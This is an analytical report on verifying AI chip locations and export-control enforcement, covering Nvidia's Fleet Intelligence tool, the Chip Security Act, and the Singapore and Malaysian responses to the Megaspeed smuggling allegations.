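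A slow reply proves much less. Traffic on the line might delay the Kuala Lumpur chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, and the limit would then be 2,800 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but a chip on a badly routed network might never answer quickly.

A verifier could show that a chip is in China only if the chip responded to a landmark in or next to China, and a smuggler has no reason to let a chip connect. The method therefore works well for clearing a site in Southeast Asia but poorly for confirming the American charge about Inner Mongolia.

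Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would respond to servers around the world, with each server's response setting a limit on where the chip could be. Verifiers would combine these overlapping limits without needing access to the building, and might learn only the chip's general location. Older chips could take part if operators added a secondary processor.

### Nvidia's location software

On 10 December 2025, the day The Information published its story about DeepSeek and smuggled Blackwells, Reuters (2025) reported that Nvidia had built technology to verify where its chips are. Nvidia had already demonstrated it in private. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, Nvidia confirmed that the software indicates which country a chip is in and said it has no kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that customers had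 to opt in. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates the general release to May 2026.

Nvidia's post on Fleet Intelligence explains the signature check in detail, but doesn't explain how the service determines location or give test results for it. The post mentions groups of machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", which might mean the customer enters the location. If so, the location is only as reliable as the customer. If Nvidia measures signal delay instead, other governments would want to see how often the measurement is wrong.

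On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said that the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

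A chip's silence is much weaker evidence if installation is optional. The 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, although that total includes other makers' chips. When almost every honest owner's chips are silent too, silence has a likelihood ratio of almost 1, which makes it almost no evidence against an owner.

Suppose instead that every operator in a country must install the tool. In any week, 2% of honestly held chips don't reply because of repairs or faults, while 90% of diverted chips don't reply. A smuggler has found a way to fake the reply for the other 10% of diverted chips. If a particular chip initially had a 30% chance of having been diverted, a missing reply would raise that chance to 95%, and a valid reply would lower it to 4%.

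Nvidia's requirement falls short of that. It doesn't cover American providers or general cloud companies, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty. The timing is another reason for caution. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions about diversion before the Senate Banking Committee three days later, so the company had a strong motive to announce something. The tool may still be effective, but the announcement alone is weak evidence that it works.

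### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, it and two other bills on China and chips were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep all three in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

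The Chip Security Act might not make chips report their location, though its name and its backers' descriptions suggest that it would. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an unreviewed machine-made summary in a database of AI laws, describes the original bill as requiring location verification before export. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that a press release from Moolenaar's committee still described it that way in March 2026. But ZDNet Korea reported that the version that passed that month did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, in order to limit the burden on them.

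The bill's Republican sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a text in June that shows how wide the choice would be. The Commerce Department could accept any of the following as a "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular "attestations" by a company with headquarters in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable
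- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing.

The second item means a company's written assurance that all its chips are accounted for, not a signature made by the hardware. If Commerce settled for such assurances, the law would add little that a third country could check.

The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. That could be the best register of American AI chips anywhere, but host governments would have no right under the text to see it. Once the bill became law, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. If the final law keeps those deadlines and the president signs it in December 2026, the rule would be due by the end of 2027.

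The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031. That seems low for a system that depends on following up chips that stop responding. If the system covered a million chips and 2% stopped responding in a week, someone would have to trace 20,000. Companies would do much of that work under the June text, and would have time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it.

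Industry and Congress disagree over whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster was again arguing for his own bill, but Nvidia's tool supports his claim, since Nvidia could hardly call the tool infeasible while requiring its customers to use it.

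Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, relies on whistleblowers instead of chips. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and would pay them between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A warehouse worker could report chips that were never connected to a network, which attestation misses.

### Signed records of a training run

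Proof of a chip's identity and location would not settle most of the argument about DeepSeek, because the open questions are which chips trained V4 and where. A signed training log could show which chips were used. During training, each chip would regularly record and sign a fingerprint of its memory contents, and the developer would keep the matching files, along with the code and data. A verifier could then repeat random stretches of the training on trusted chips, as in the scheme with power meters, and compare the results with the signed fingerprints. The signatures tie the calculations to particular chips, and the repeated stretches tie them to the finished model.

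The compute needed to check the log depends on how finely the developer divides the run. As with missing chips, checking 59 random stretches gives a 95% chance of catching a log that is 5% false. A 60-day run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek disclosed for V3, uses about 123,000 chip-days. If the developer divides it into 1,000 stretches, the 59 checks take about 7,250 chip-days, or four weeks on 256 trusted chips. With 10,000 stretches, they take about three days on the same 256 chips.

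Dividing the training run into shorter stretches requires more storage, because the developer has to save the model's full state at the start of each one. If training uses 12 bytes per parameter, each save for a model of V3's size takes about 8 terabytes. A thousand saves would take about 8,000 terabytes, and ten thousand about 80,000.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could then add up the chip-hours in its verified logs to show that too few unverified hours remain for a forbidden training run. They call the argument non-trivial, and point out that a verifier can repeat a workload only on computers that both sides trust not to leak it.

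No commercial product does this yet. Fleet Intelligence keeps graphs of power use, errors and downtime, but Nvidia's post describes signatures only for the integrity check. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with logs, including how to spot code and data designed to fool a check that reruns only part of the work. Results can also differ slightly between two honest runs, so some cheating could pass as normal variation. The Baker report is a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed.

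If V4's chips had kept such a log and responded to a landmark server in Singapore while they worked, DeepSeek could have shown that it rented Blackwells in Malaysia and had none in Inner Mongolia. It can't produce that proof now because the chips would have had to sign the log at the time. Even a perfect log would identify the chips but not the customer, so a Malaysian data centre would still have to show its contracts.

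### Who holds the root key?

A third state that accepts a signed statement from an Nvidia chip is trusting Nvidia to certify the keys, decide which firmware counts as genuine, and run the service that checks both. Washington has authority over Nvidia and could order it to certify a false key or change the list of approved firmware. An intelligence agency might also get hold of the root key without telling the company. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Huawei would hold the same position for its own chips, and Beijing could put the same pressure on it. A log signed by Ascend chips showing that they had trained a DeepSeek model would support an account that Beijing favors.

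Whom a statement favours therefore matters as much as its signature. A report from Nvidia's system that every chip in a Malaysian data centre is present would disappoint American hawks but please Nvidia, which sold the chips. A report that 5,000 had gone missing would please the hawks and embarrass Nvidia. Since each report would suit someone involved, a third state should ask who would have had to help fake it. Washington would probably need Nvidia's help, or its key, to fake missing chips, while an operator could fake a full data centre by tampering with a few servers.

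Third states can reduce this dependence at little cost. Malaysia could run its own landmark, send its own challenges and check the signatures against Nvidia's public certificates, without using Nvidia's service. Nobody in Washington could then alter a result before Malaysia received it. Malaysia would still have to trust that Nvidia had certified only real chips and kept its root key safe.

### What a leaked key would allow

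Anyone who copies a chip's private key can impersonate that chip from anywhere. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply on behalf of a server in Shenzhen, and the delay test would correctly show that a device near Singapore holds the key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem in locating chips remotely.

The theft of the maker's root key would be far worse. The thief could certify any number of chips that don't exist, and every later statement from that maker's chips would be open to doubt. Even after a mere rumour of such a theft, a company incriminated by a signed log could say that the Americans had forged it, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

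Leaked keys mostly weaken the evidence that a chip has not been diverted. In the earlier example, a smuggler could fake a valid reply for 10% of diverted chips. If copied keys raised that to 50%, a valid reply would lower the chance of diversion from 30% to only 18%, instead of 4%. Silence would still raise it to 91%, compared with 95% without the leak. Leaked keys are therefore a bigger problem for governments that use such a system to clear data centres than for those that use it to find suspects.

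### Making the evidence less partisan

One remedy is to open the design to inspection. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, heavily vetted designs for the parts of a chip that start it securely and protect its secrets. Chipmakers would adopt those designs, and examiners would scan finished chips to check whether they matched. That would meet part of Beijing's complaint about the H20, because Chinese engineers could inspect the design themselves. But nobody has solved the problem of matching a finished chip to its published design, Nvidia and Huawei would have to reveal part of their work, and operators might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

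The two sides could instead jointly build a device that attaches outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe a network tap, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check that it fits the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips, while the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one design, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, could take less than two years to develop and test. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still called it an open question whether methods outside the chip could cover every case.

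A verifier could also demand two signatures on each reply, one from the maker's root and one from a second party, such as the host government or the rival power. If a smuggler could fake each signature for 10% of diverted chips, and faking one didn't make it easier to fake the other, they could fake both for only 1%. A reply with two valid signatures would then lower the chance of diversion from 30% to below 1%. But the two keys must be hard to steal together. If the second key were in a removable processor, a smuggler could leave that processor in Malaysia and send the chips to China. Either signer could also block verification, so honest data centres would look guilty if Beijing or Washington stopped signing during a dispute.

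Physical inspection is already possible and works well with attestation. An inspector can connect directly to a randomly chosen chip, send it a challenge to confirm that the key is in the room, and open the server to check that the key belongs to a real chip. Inspectors need repeated access to the site, which Malaysia would probably grant in Johor and China would probably refuse in Inner Mongolia.

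| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Hidden functions in the signing hardware | Makers reveal designs, and operators may replace old chips | Unsolved research problems |
| Jointly built device outside the chip | False statements by the chip or its maker | Access to sites, new equipment | Under two years for one design, by a 2024 estimate |
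| Two independent signatures | Forgery by one government, or one leaked key | Either signer can block the evidence | Known mathematics, but needs an agreed second signer |
| Physical inspection | Copied keys, chips missing from a declared site | Repeated access | Available now |

### The price that Beijing attached

When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' tracking bill as a reason for suspicion. Since then, adding a location function to an American chip has given Beijing an argument, even if the function is public and harmless. Nvidia's first design was mild for a tracking tool, since it was optional and reported only the country. Nvidia also published the source code of the program that runs on the server, and says the program can read data but not change settings. The Chinese accusation may have encouraged those choices, though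 customers elsewhere would probably have wanted them anyway. It may also have helped soften the Chip Security Act, but American companies had their own objections to the cost.

By November 2026 Nvidia had less to lose in China. It had told investors not to expect Chinese revenue, according to Eastland, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Congress had become the more urgent danger. This may help explain why Nvidia made its tool compulsory for some customers a year after introducing it as an option.

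The burden now falls more on Southeast Asia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, points out that Nvidia's measures especially affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Data centres there must install a program that prepares them for audits by the US Commerce Department. Chinese customers may dislike that, and if a host government relied on the results, Beijing would probably call them American surveillance.

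### Could a location function serve as a weapon?

China objects that a function that locates a chip could also help an enemy target it or switch it off. The argument about physical targeting is weak, because a limit of 600 km is too coarse to aim by and satellites already find the largest data centres.

Cyberattack is a more realistic worry. Fleet Intelligence collects driver and firmware versions, power use and activity. An attacker with that data would know which machines run outdated software and when they are busiest. Chinese operators can read the program's code to see what it sends, but they can't see what happens to the data on Nvidia's servers.

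The strongest part of the objection is about control. Signing a statement can't stop a chip from working, but the maker also controls the firmware. An update could add the sort of check that Yuyuantiantian described, so that the chip would work only if it had recently answered a landmark in a permitted country. This restriction, known as *geofencing*, would turn the location check into a kill switch without changing the hardware.

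American drafts offer limited reassurance. Huizenga's June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing, or location functions that need physical changes to the chip. But it doesn't forbid them, leaves the department's other powers unchanged, and allows stricter mechanisms after later reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". She didn't ask for a way to disable chips, but a buyer in China has no guarantee that Congress will stop at tagging.

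Researchers who want international agreements on AI often want both kill switches and verification by the chips themselves. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include each function, and the two led by Aaron Scher include both. Even jointly built devices could combine verification with control over the chip. The secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could decide which other chips a chip may communicate with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

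China's objection is therefore reasonable for chips on its own soil, even though Beijing also gains by raising it. The objection is much weaker in Malaysia, where the host could run the landmark and the location check doesn't need the ability to shut chips down. For devices that do have that ability, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If Beijing were one of those parties, Washington could not shut down a Chinese data centre alone, but neither government could rely on the device to enforce a rule against the other.

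## How did Singapore and Malaysia judge the Megaspeed allegations?

Neither government has endorsed or rejected the American suspicion that Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips to China. Singapore investigated only whether anyone had lied there about where servers were going, and as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have charged the company. Malaysia's trade minister at first saw no reason to investigate, but two weeks later his government was checking customs records and preparing to advise data centres to exclude Megaspeed.

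Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in some of them. Investigations of the company began long before November 2026, when the scandal over its former head led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia and the governments of Singapore and Malaysia had to answer questions about Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

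### The American account

The US Commerce and Justice departments published their version on 16 November. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), they explained that they don't usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information. Business Today summarises the sequence they gave:

- In 2024 Commerce began investigating, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
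- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, Commerce agents and Singapore police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, and neither the United States nor Singapore appears to have charged either of them by early December. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's article in The Legal 500, notes that the departments didn't identify the regulations at issue or the items involved.

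They also do not seem to have disclosed what the June check found, the result a third state would most want to see. The agents may not have had many servers to count. Singapore later said that the servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. If the agents visited Megaspeed's Singapore premises, as the presence of Singapore police suggests, they could examine paperwork and question managers, but the servers were in another country.

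Singapore confirms that the check took place on 24 June 2025. It can't confirm that the American inquiry began in 2024, because it learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the check. The 2024 date is somewhat more believable because it also reflects badly on Commerce. It makes the department look alert, but it means that Commerce took about two years to blacklist the company, and critics were attacking it for that delay.

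Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November it said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously and would work with the US government, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the company was also investigating its own export practices, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that it had announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit would be good evidence if an outside firm matched serial numbers to working chips in the racks, but it would add little to the denial if Megaspeed's own staff did the counting.

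Some American officials also suspect that the former chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that US officials disagreed about the evidence and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. A New York Times investigation of 3 December, carried in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, reports that US intelligence officials have determined that she gave information to Chinese intelligence officers. The suspicion remains unproven in public and has little bearing on where the chips went, since a company can smuggle chips without links to an intelligence service, or have such links without smuggling.

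### What Singapore investigated

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it punishes people who lie to suppliers. Because of American export controls, server makers such as Dell ask buyers who will use the machines. If a buyer in Singapore knowingly gives a false answer, the police can treat it as fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

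Singapore's investigation began in February 2025 with an anonymous tip. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, as saying that the tip did not come from the United States or any other state. It is hard to see how he could be certain of that if the tip was anonymous. But if he was right, two governments came to suspect Megaspeed separately, which is stronger evidence than one government repeating another's suspicion. The investigation covered several companies, so it was weaker evidence about any one of them.

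Police have since charged four people and four other companies. In *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the Singapore Police Force alleges that officers of three related companies, the Aperia Group, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Police also allege that Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life, told Super Micro that the company would hold the servers and lease them out. One of the accused allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house, which police have barred its owner from selling.

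These cases show that Singapore will prosecute when it thinks it has proof, even if the offence matters only to Washington. They may also overlap with the Megaspeed case. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief seemingly confirms China accessed restricted America-made AI chips* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Li may have played a key role in diverting chips to China. He is on bail, and no court has tested either allegation.

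### Singapore's findings and its complaint

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, on 12 November 2026. In February 2026 police had concluded, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, that there was insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. However, they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her impounded passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. The ministry said Singapore had not investigated her for espionage. Megaspeed and six other people were still under investigation, and none of the six had been in Singapore since February 2025.

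Her formal position may have made her harder to prosecute. She was a director of the company only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, though the ministry describes her as its chief executive, its chairperson and one of its key controllers. Police would have had to link her to a particular false declaration, which someone else may have signed.

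The ministry also complained that Singapore had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States. In context, the complaint is about Super Micro, which had also given Singapore only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025, and from September it repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help.

Singapore had a motive to complain about missing American records, which gave it a convenient explanation for having let a woman whom Washington was investigating leave the country nine months earlier. But it gave a date for the meeting and named the agencies, so Washington could easily have contradicted a false claim. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reported that when The Straits Times asked about the claim, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department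 pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro arrests. Ministers from the two countries had discussed the case in Washington and promised to keep talking, without disclosing details.

The Justice Department's answer suggests an innocent reason for its reluctance. American prosecutors were building a case against Super Micro's co-founder while Singapore was asking for help with the company, and they may not have wanted to share evidence before the arrests. That explanation is weaker for the months after March 2026, when the case was public.

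American reluctance can't fully explain why Singapore hasn't charged Megaspeed either. Police did charge Li and the Aperia officers over statements to Super Micro, so they found evidence about that supplier somewhere, perhaps on the buyers' own computers. Either they found nothing comparable at Megaspeed, or the proof depended on records abroad. Shanmugam warned in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". Singapore's failure to find enough evidence is therefore only weak evidence that Megaspeed did nothing wrong.

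### Malaysia's answer changes

Malaysia's position shifted several times in two weeks.

| Date in November 2026 | What Malaysia said | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The trade minister saw no "credible evidence or a formal request" to justify an investigation | News of Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head broke over the weekend |
| 12 | He had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, but wanted a law on data-centre disclosure | Shares in a Malaysian data-centre company were falling |
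| 13 | The ministry denied clearing anyone and was checking customs records; the prime minister saw no sign of onward shipment | Singapore had published its account the day before |
| 18 | Data centres must comply with the US rules | Washington had released the remote-access rule |
| 24 | Data centres would receive advice not to serve the blacklisted companies | Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix |

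The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had a legal reason for his first answer. If Speedmatrix bought chips for its own use in data centres, he said on 12 November, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and its data centres don't have to reveal who uses them, as The Straits Times explains in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A Malaysian company could therefore rent chips in Johor to a Chinese customer without breaking Malaysian rules.

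His ministry's statement a day later was more careful. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said the visits were routine and did not mean it had cleared the company. It was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had "not been any indication" of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. This was almost worthless as evidence, because his officials had only just started looking. Suppose a third state again puts the chance that chips left illegally at 30%. A government that hasn't searched will almost always report no sign of smuggling, say in 95% of cases where it happened and all cases where it didn't, so its statement lowers the chance only to 29%. If a proper customs check would miss 40% of illegal shipments and never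 raise a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance to about 15%. Malaysia could have made a much more useful statement a few months later, once officials had had time to search.

The statements about requests are also hard to reconcile. Anwar said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. But Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information, and the November account refers to requests to other "destination jurisdictions". Perhaps police asked their counterparts informally, or Singapore's questions to Malaysia named other companies. Either way, a government that waits for a formal request will learn little from not receiving one, because Washington may not want to alert a suspect or reveal a source, and Singapore may think an informal inquiry is faster.

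### After the blacklisting

A week after releasing the remote-access rule, which also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and Malaysia, Commerce put seven companies on its trade blacklist. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) lists three in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and the Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions), two in Malaysia (Speedmatrix and MSFusion), and Megaspeed's Thai and Indonesian companies.

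Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the listed companies. The advice goes somewhat further than the blacklist, which mainly restricts supplying them with American goods and technology. The trade ministry also checked the American list against its own records and corrected a detail, clarifying that the Indonesian company was neither registered in Malaysia nor a data-centre tenant there. It did not comment on the reason for the listing.

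Singapore's position changed little. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the country was looking only at breaches of its own laws and was still discussing the case with the Americans. Wong repeated that there was "no basis for further prosecution" of the former chief executive.

Reporters have since published more about Megaspeed than either government has. According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*, Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, for Nvidia hardware subject to US controls. They include a $1.52 billion order linked to Apex for 440 Blackwell systems. The records don't identify the final users of the computing power or show that any hardware went to China. The Apex deals fit renting well, since they amended an existing agreement for computing services. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted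 chips in violation of US restrictions.

The evidence of physical diversion comes mostly from unnamed people. The Financial Times reported on 21 November that Speedmatrix had imported $4.6 billion of chips from the server maker Aivres, and its sources said that many had reached China through shell companies, according to Hindustan Times. Malaysian customs could confirm the import figure, but the claim that chips reached China so far rests only on those sources. Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, said the next day that chips had "ended up in places that they should not". His example was the Super Micro case, so his remark adds no evidence about Megaspeed.

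Anwar could therefore be right that no chips had left even if Chinese companies were using them, as Washington alleged. His answer addressed diversion, but much of the documentary evidence points to remote access, which Malaysian law allowed.

### The cost to Malaysia

Malaysia had a great deal at stake. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

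The financial damage began before Washington published its rule. Between 10 and 13 November YTL Power, whose group runs data centres as an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or about US$1.3 billion, as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. Bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and expected delays of up to six months. Lenders, like the accusers, can act on a charge without deciding whether it is true. One banker said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

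Approvals of data-centre investment seem to have fallen before the scandal, so not all of the slowdown is due to Megaspeed. Approved investment reached RM123.5 billion by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). If that total was compiled the same way as the first-half total, approvals were about RM28 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of RM48 billion in the first two, though large projects make such figures vary a lot.

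### What moved the two governments?

Evidence seems to have mattered most in Singapore. Police raided 22 locations, charged the people they thought they could convict, and declined to charge the former chief executive despite American interest in her. The government also had a reputation to protect as a trading hub, so it had reasons to be strict with smugglers and to avoid appearing to act for the US Commerce Department. An inquiry limited to Singapore law served both aims.

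Malaysia's policy changed more than the public evidence did. Singapore's statement of 12 November was new and came from a neighbour with no obvious interest in accusing Malaysia, so it may have prompted the customs checks the next day. The fall in YTL Power's shares and the expected American rule would explain the checks equally well, and the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. A formal request can't explain the change, since Anwar said on the day of the announcement that there had been none.

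Other governments shouldn't count Malaysia's advice to shut out Megaspeed as support for the American charge, because Malaysia could have had good reason to give it even if it doubted the charge. Washington published no proof with its blacklist, and Malaysia responded within a day. In an invented example, turning the seven companies away costs Malaysia RM1 billion in lost business, while continuing to host them carries a 10% chance of American penalties costing RM20 billion. The expected cost of hosting them is RM2 billion, so Malaysia should turn them away whether it thinks the charge is 5% or 95% likely to be true.

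Malaysia risks losing Chinese tenants if it offends Beijing, but offending Washington is the greater risk because it may lose the chips, and its data centres have nothing to rent out without them. Nvidia already caps Chinese customers at 49% of its Malaysian partners' business. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, suggested that stricter oversight could make Malaysia a secure destination for AI investment and less dependent on Chinese demand.

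The US government's conduct also made its allegation look weaker than it may have been. It did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, so a Malaysian official could reasonably ask why Malaysia should act before the US did. According to the New York Times investigation, shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, despite Nvidia's sales block. If Treasury Secretary Bessent was right that four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months, the US government misled the governments whose help it now expected by staying silent during that time.

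### The date of Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia had already tightened its rules by requiring a permit for anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of American origin or moves them through the country. The Straits Times dates the requirement to July 2025, and Reuters wrote in November 2026 that Malaysia had imposed it "last year", after pressure from Washington. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo reportedly dated "additional requirements" for these exports to July 2026. The 2025 date is very probably right, and the later one may be a slip or refer to a further tightening.

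In the Megaspeed case, anyone who sent those $800 million of later deliveries on to China without a permit broke Malaysian law if the permit rule began in July 2025, but may not have if it began in July 2026. For chips that left before July 2025, Malaysia would have to rely on its older Strategic Trade Act or on false customs declarations. The ministry's customs check could therefore find that chips went to China but that nobody broke the permit rule.

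### A Malaysian record of chips

Malaysia also plans to collect its own evidence. Johari said in November that data centres would have to disclose their operators, their locations, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027.

With the import figures and export permits, Malaysian officials could estimate how many of an operator's controlled chips should still be in the country. If the operator has imported 10,000 and has permits to export 1,000, about 9,000 should remain, apart from any it has scrapped. Officials could then check a random sample if operators also had to declare serial numbers.

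The duty would also have to fall on the right company. Speedmatrix was a tenant, and MBSB Research analyst Royce Tan notes that operators who supply only the building and power may know little about who uses the computing capacity. A law that applied only to the building's owner might miss a tenant like Speedmatrix. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, which it needs to judge an allegation of remote access. Most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

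Johari has said that the rules will cover only chips subject to US export controls. That limits the burden and addresses the allegation Malaysia faces, but it also makes missing chips harder to detect from a site's electricity use. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts, and secretly ships half of them to China. If it installs about 4,400 Huawei chips in their place, the site still draws about 14 megawatts, and the operator doesn't have to declare the replacements. If Washington changed its control list, the chips Malaysia counts would change too.

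The US licence deadline for existing data centres is in mid-February 2027, probably before the Malaysian law, so the US government may learn who the centres' Chinese customers are before Malaysia's does. Tan, the MBSB analyst, suggests a confidential reporting system to help Malaysia catch up. Operators would be more willing to report confidentially, but other governments would have to rely on Malaysia's account of the records.

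## Whom would other states believe?

In most countries polled in 2026, more people thought well of China than of the United States. The gap is very wide in Malaysia, which nevertheless acted on an American blacklist within a day. Surveys of trust are a poor guide to how a government will respond to an allegation, because its response depends heavily on what it would lose by acting or by doing nothing. A neutral check could reassure governments that trust neither accuser, but no organization that both Washington and Beijing accept has the authority to carry one out.

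### What the surveys found

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted from February to May. Respondents gave their opinion of the US and China and said whether they had confidence in each country's president "to do the right thing regarding world affairs".

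For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 opinion-makers, mostly from business, government, research and the media, in January and February for Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. Respondents said how confident they were that each power would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance.

Each cell gives the percentage for the United States first and China second.

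| Country | Favourable view (public) | Confidence in Trump / Xi (public) | Trust in US / China (opinion-makers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 19 / 75 | 13 / 66 | 27 / 36 |
| Singapore | 34 / 73 | 19 / 67 | 15 / 37 |
| Indonesia | 29 / 72 | 20 / 62 | 17 / 36 |
| Thailand | 36 / 69 | 19 / 53 | 39 / 40 |
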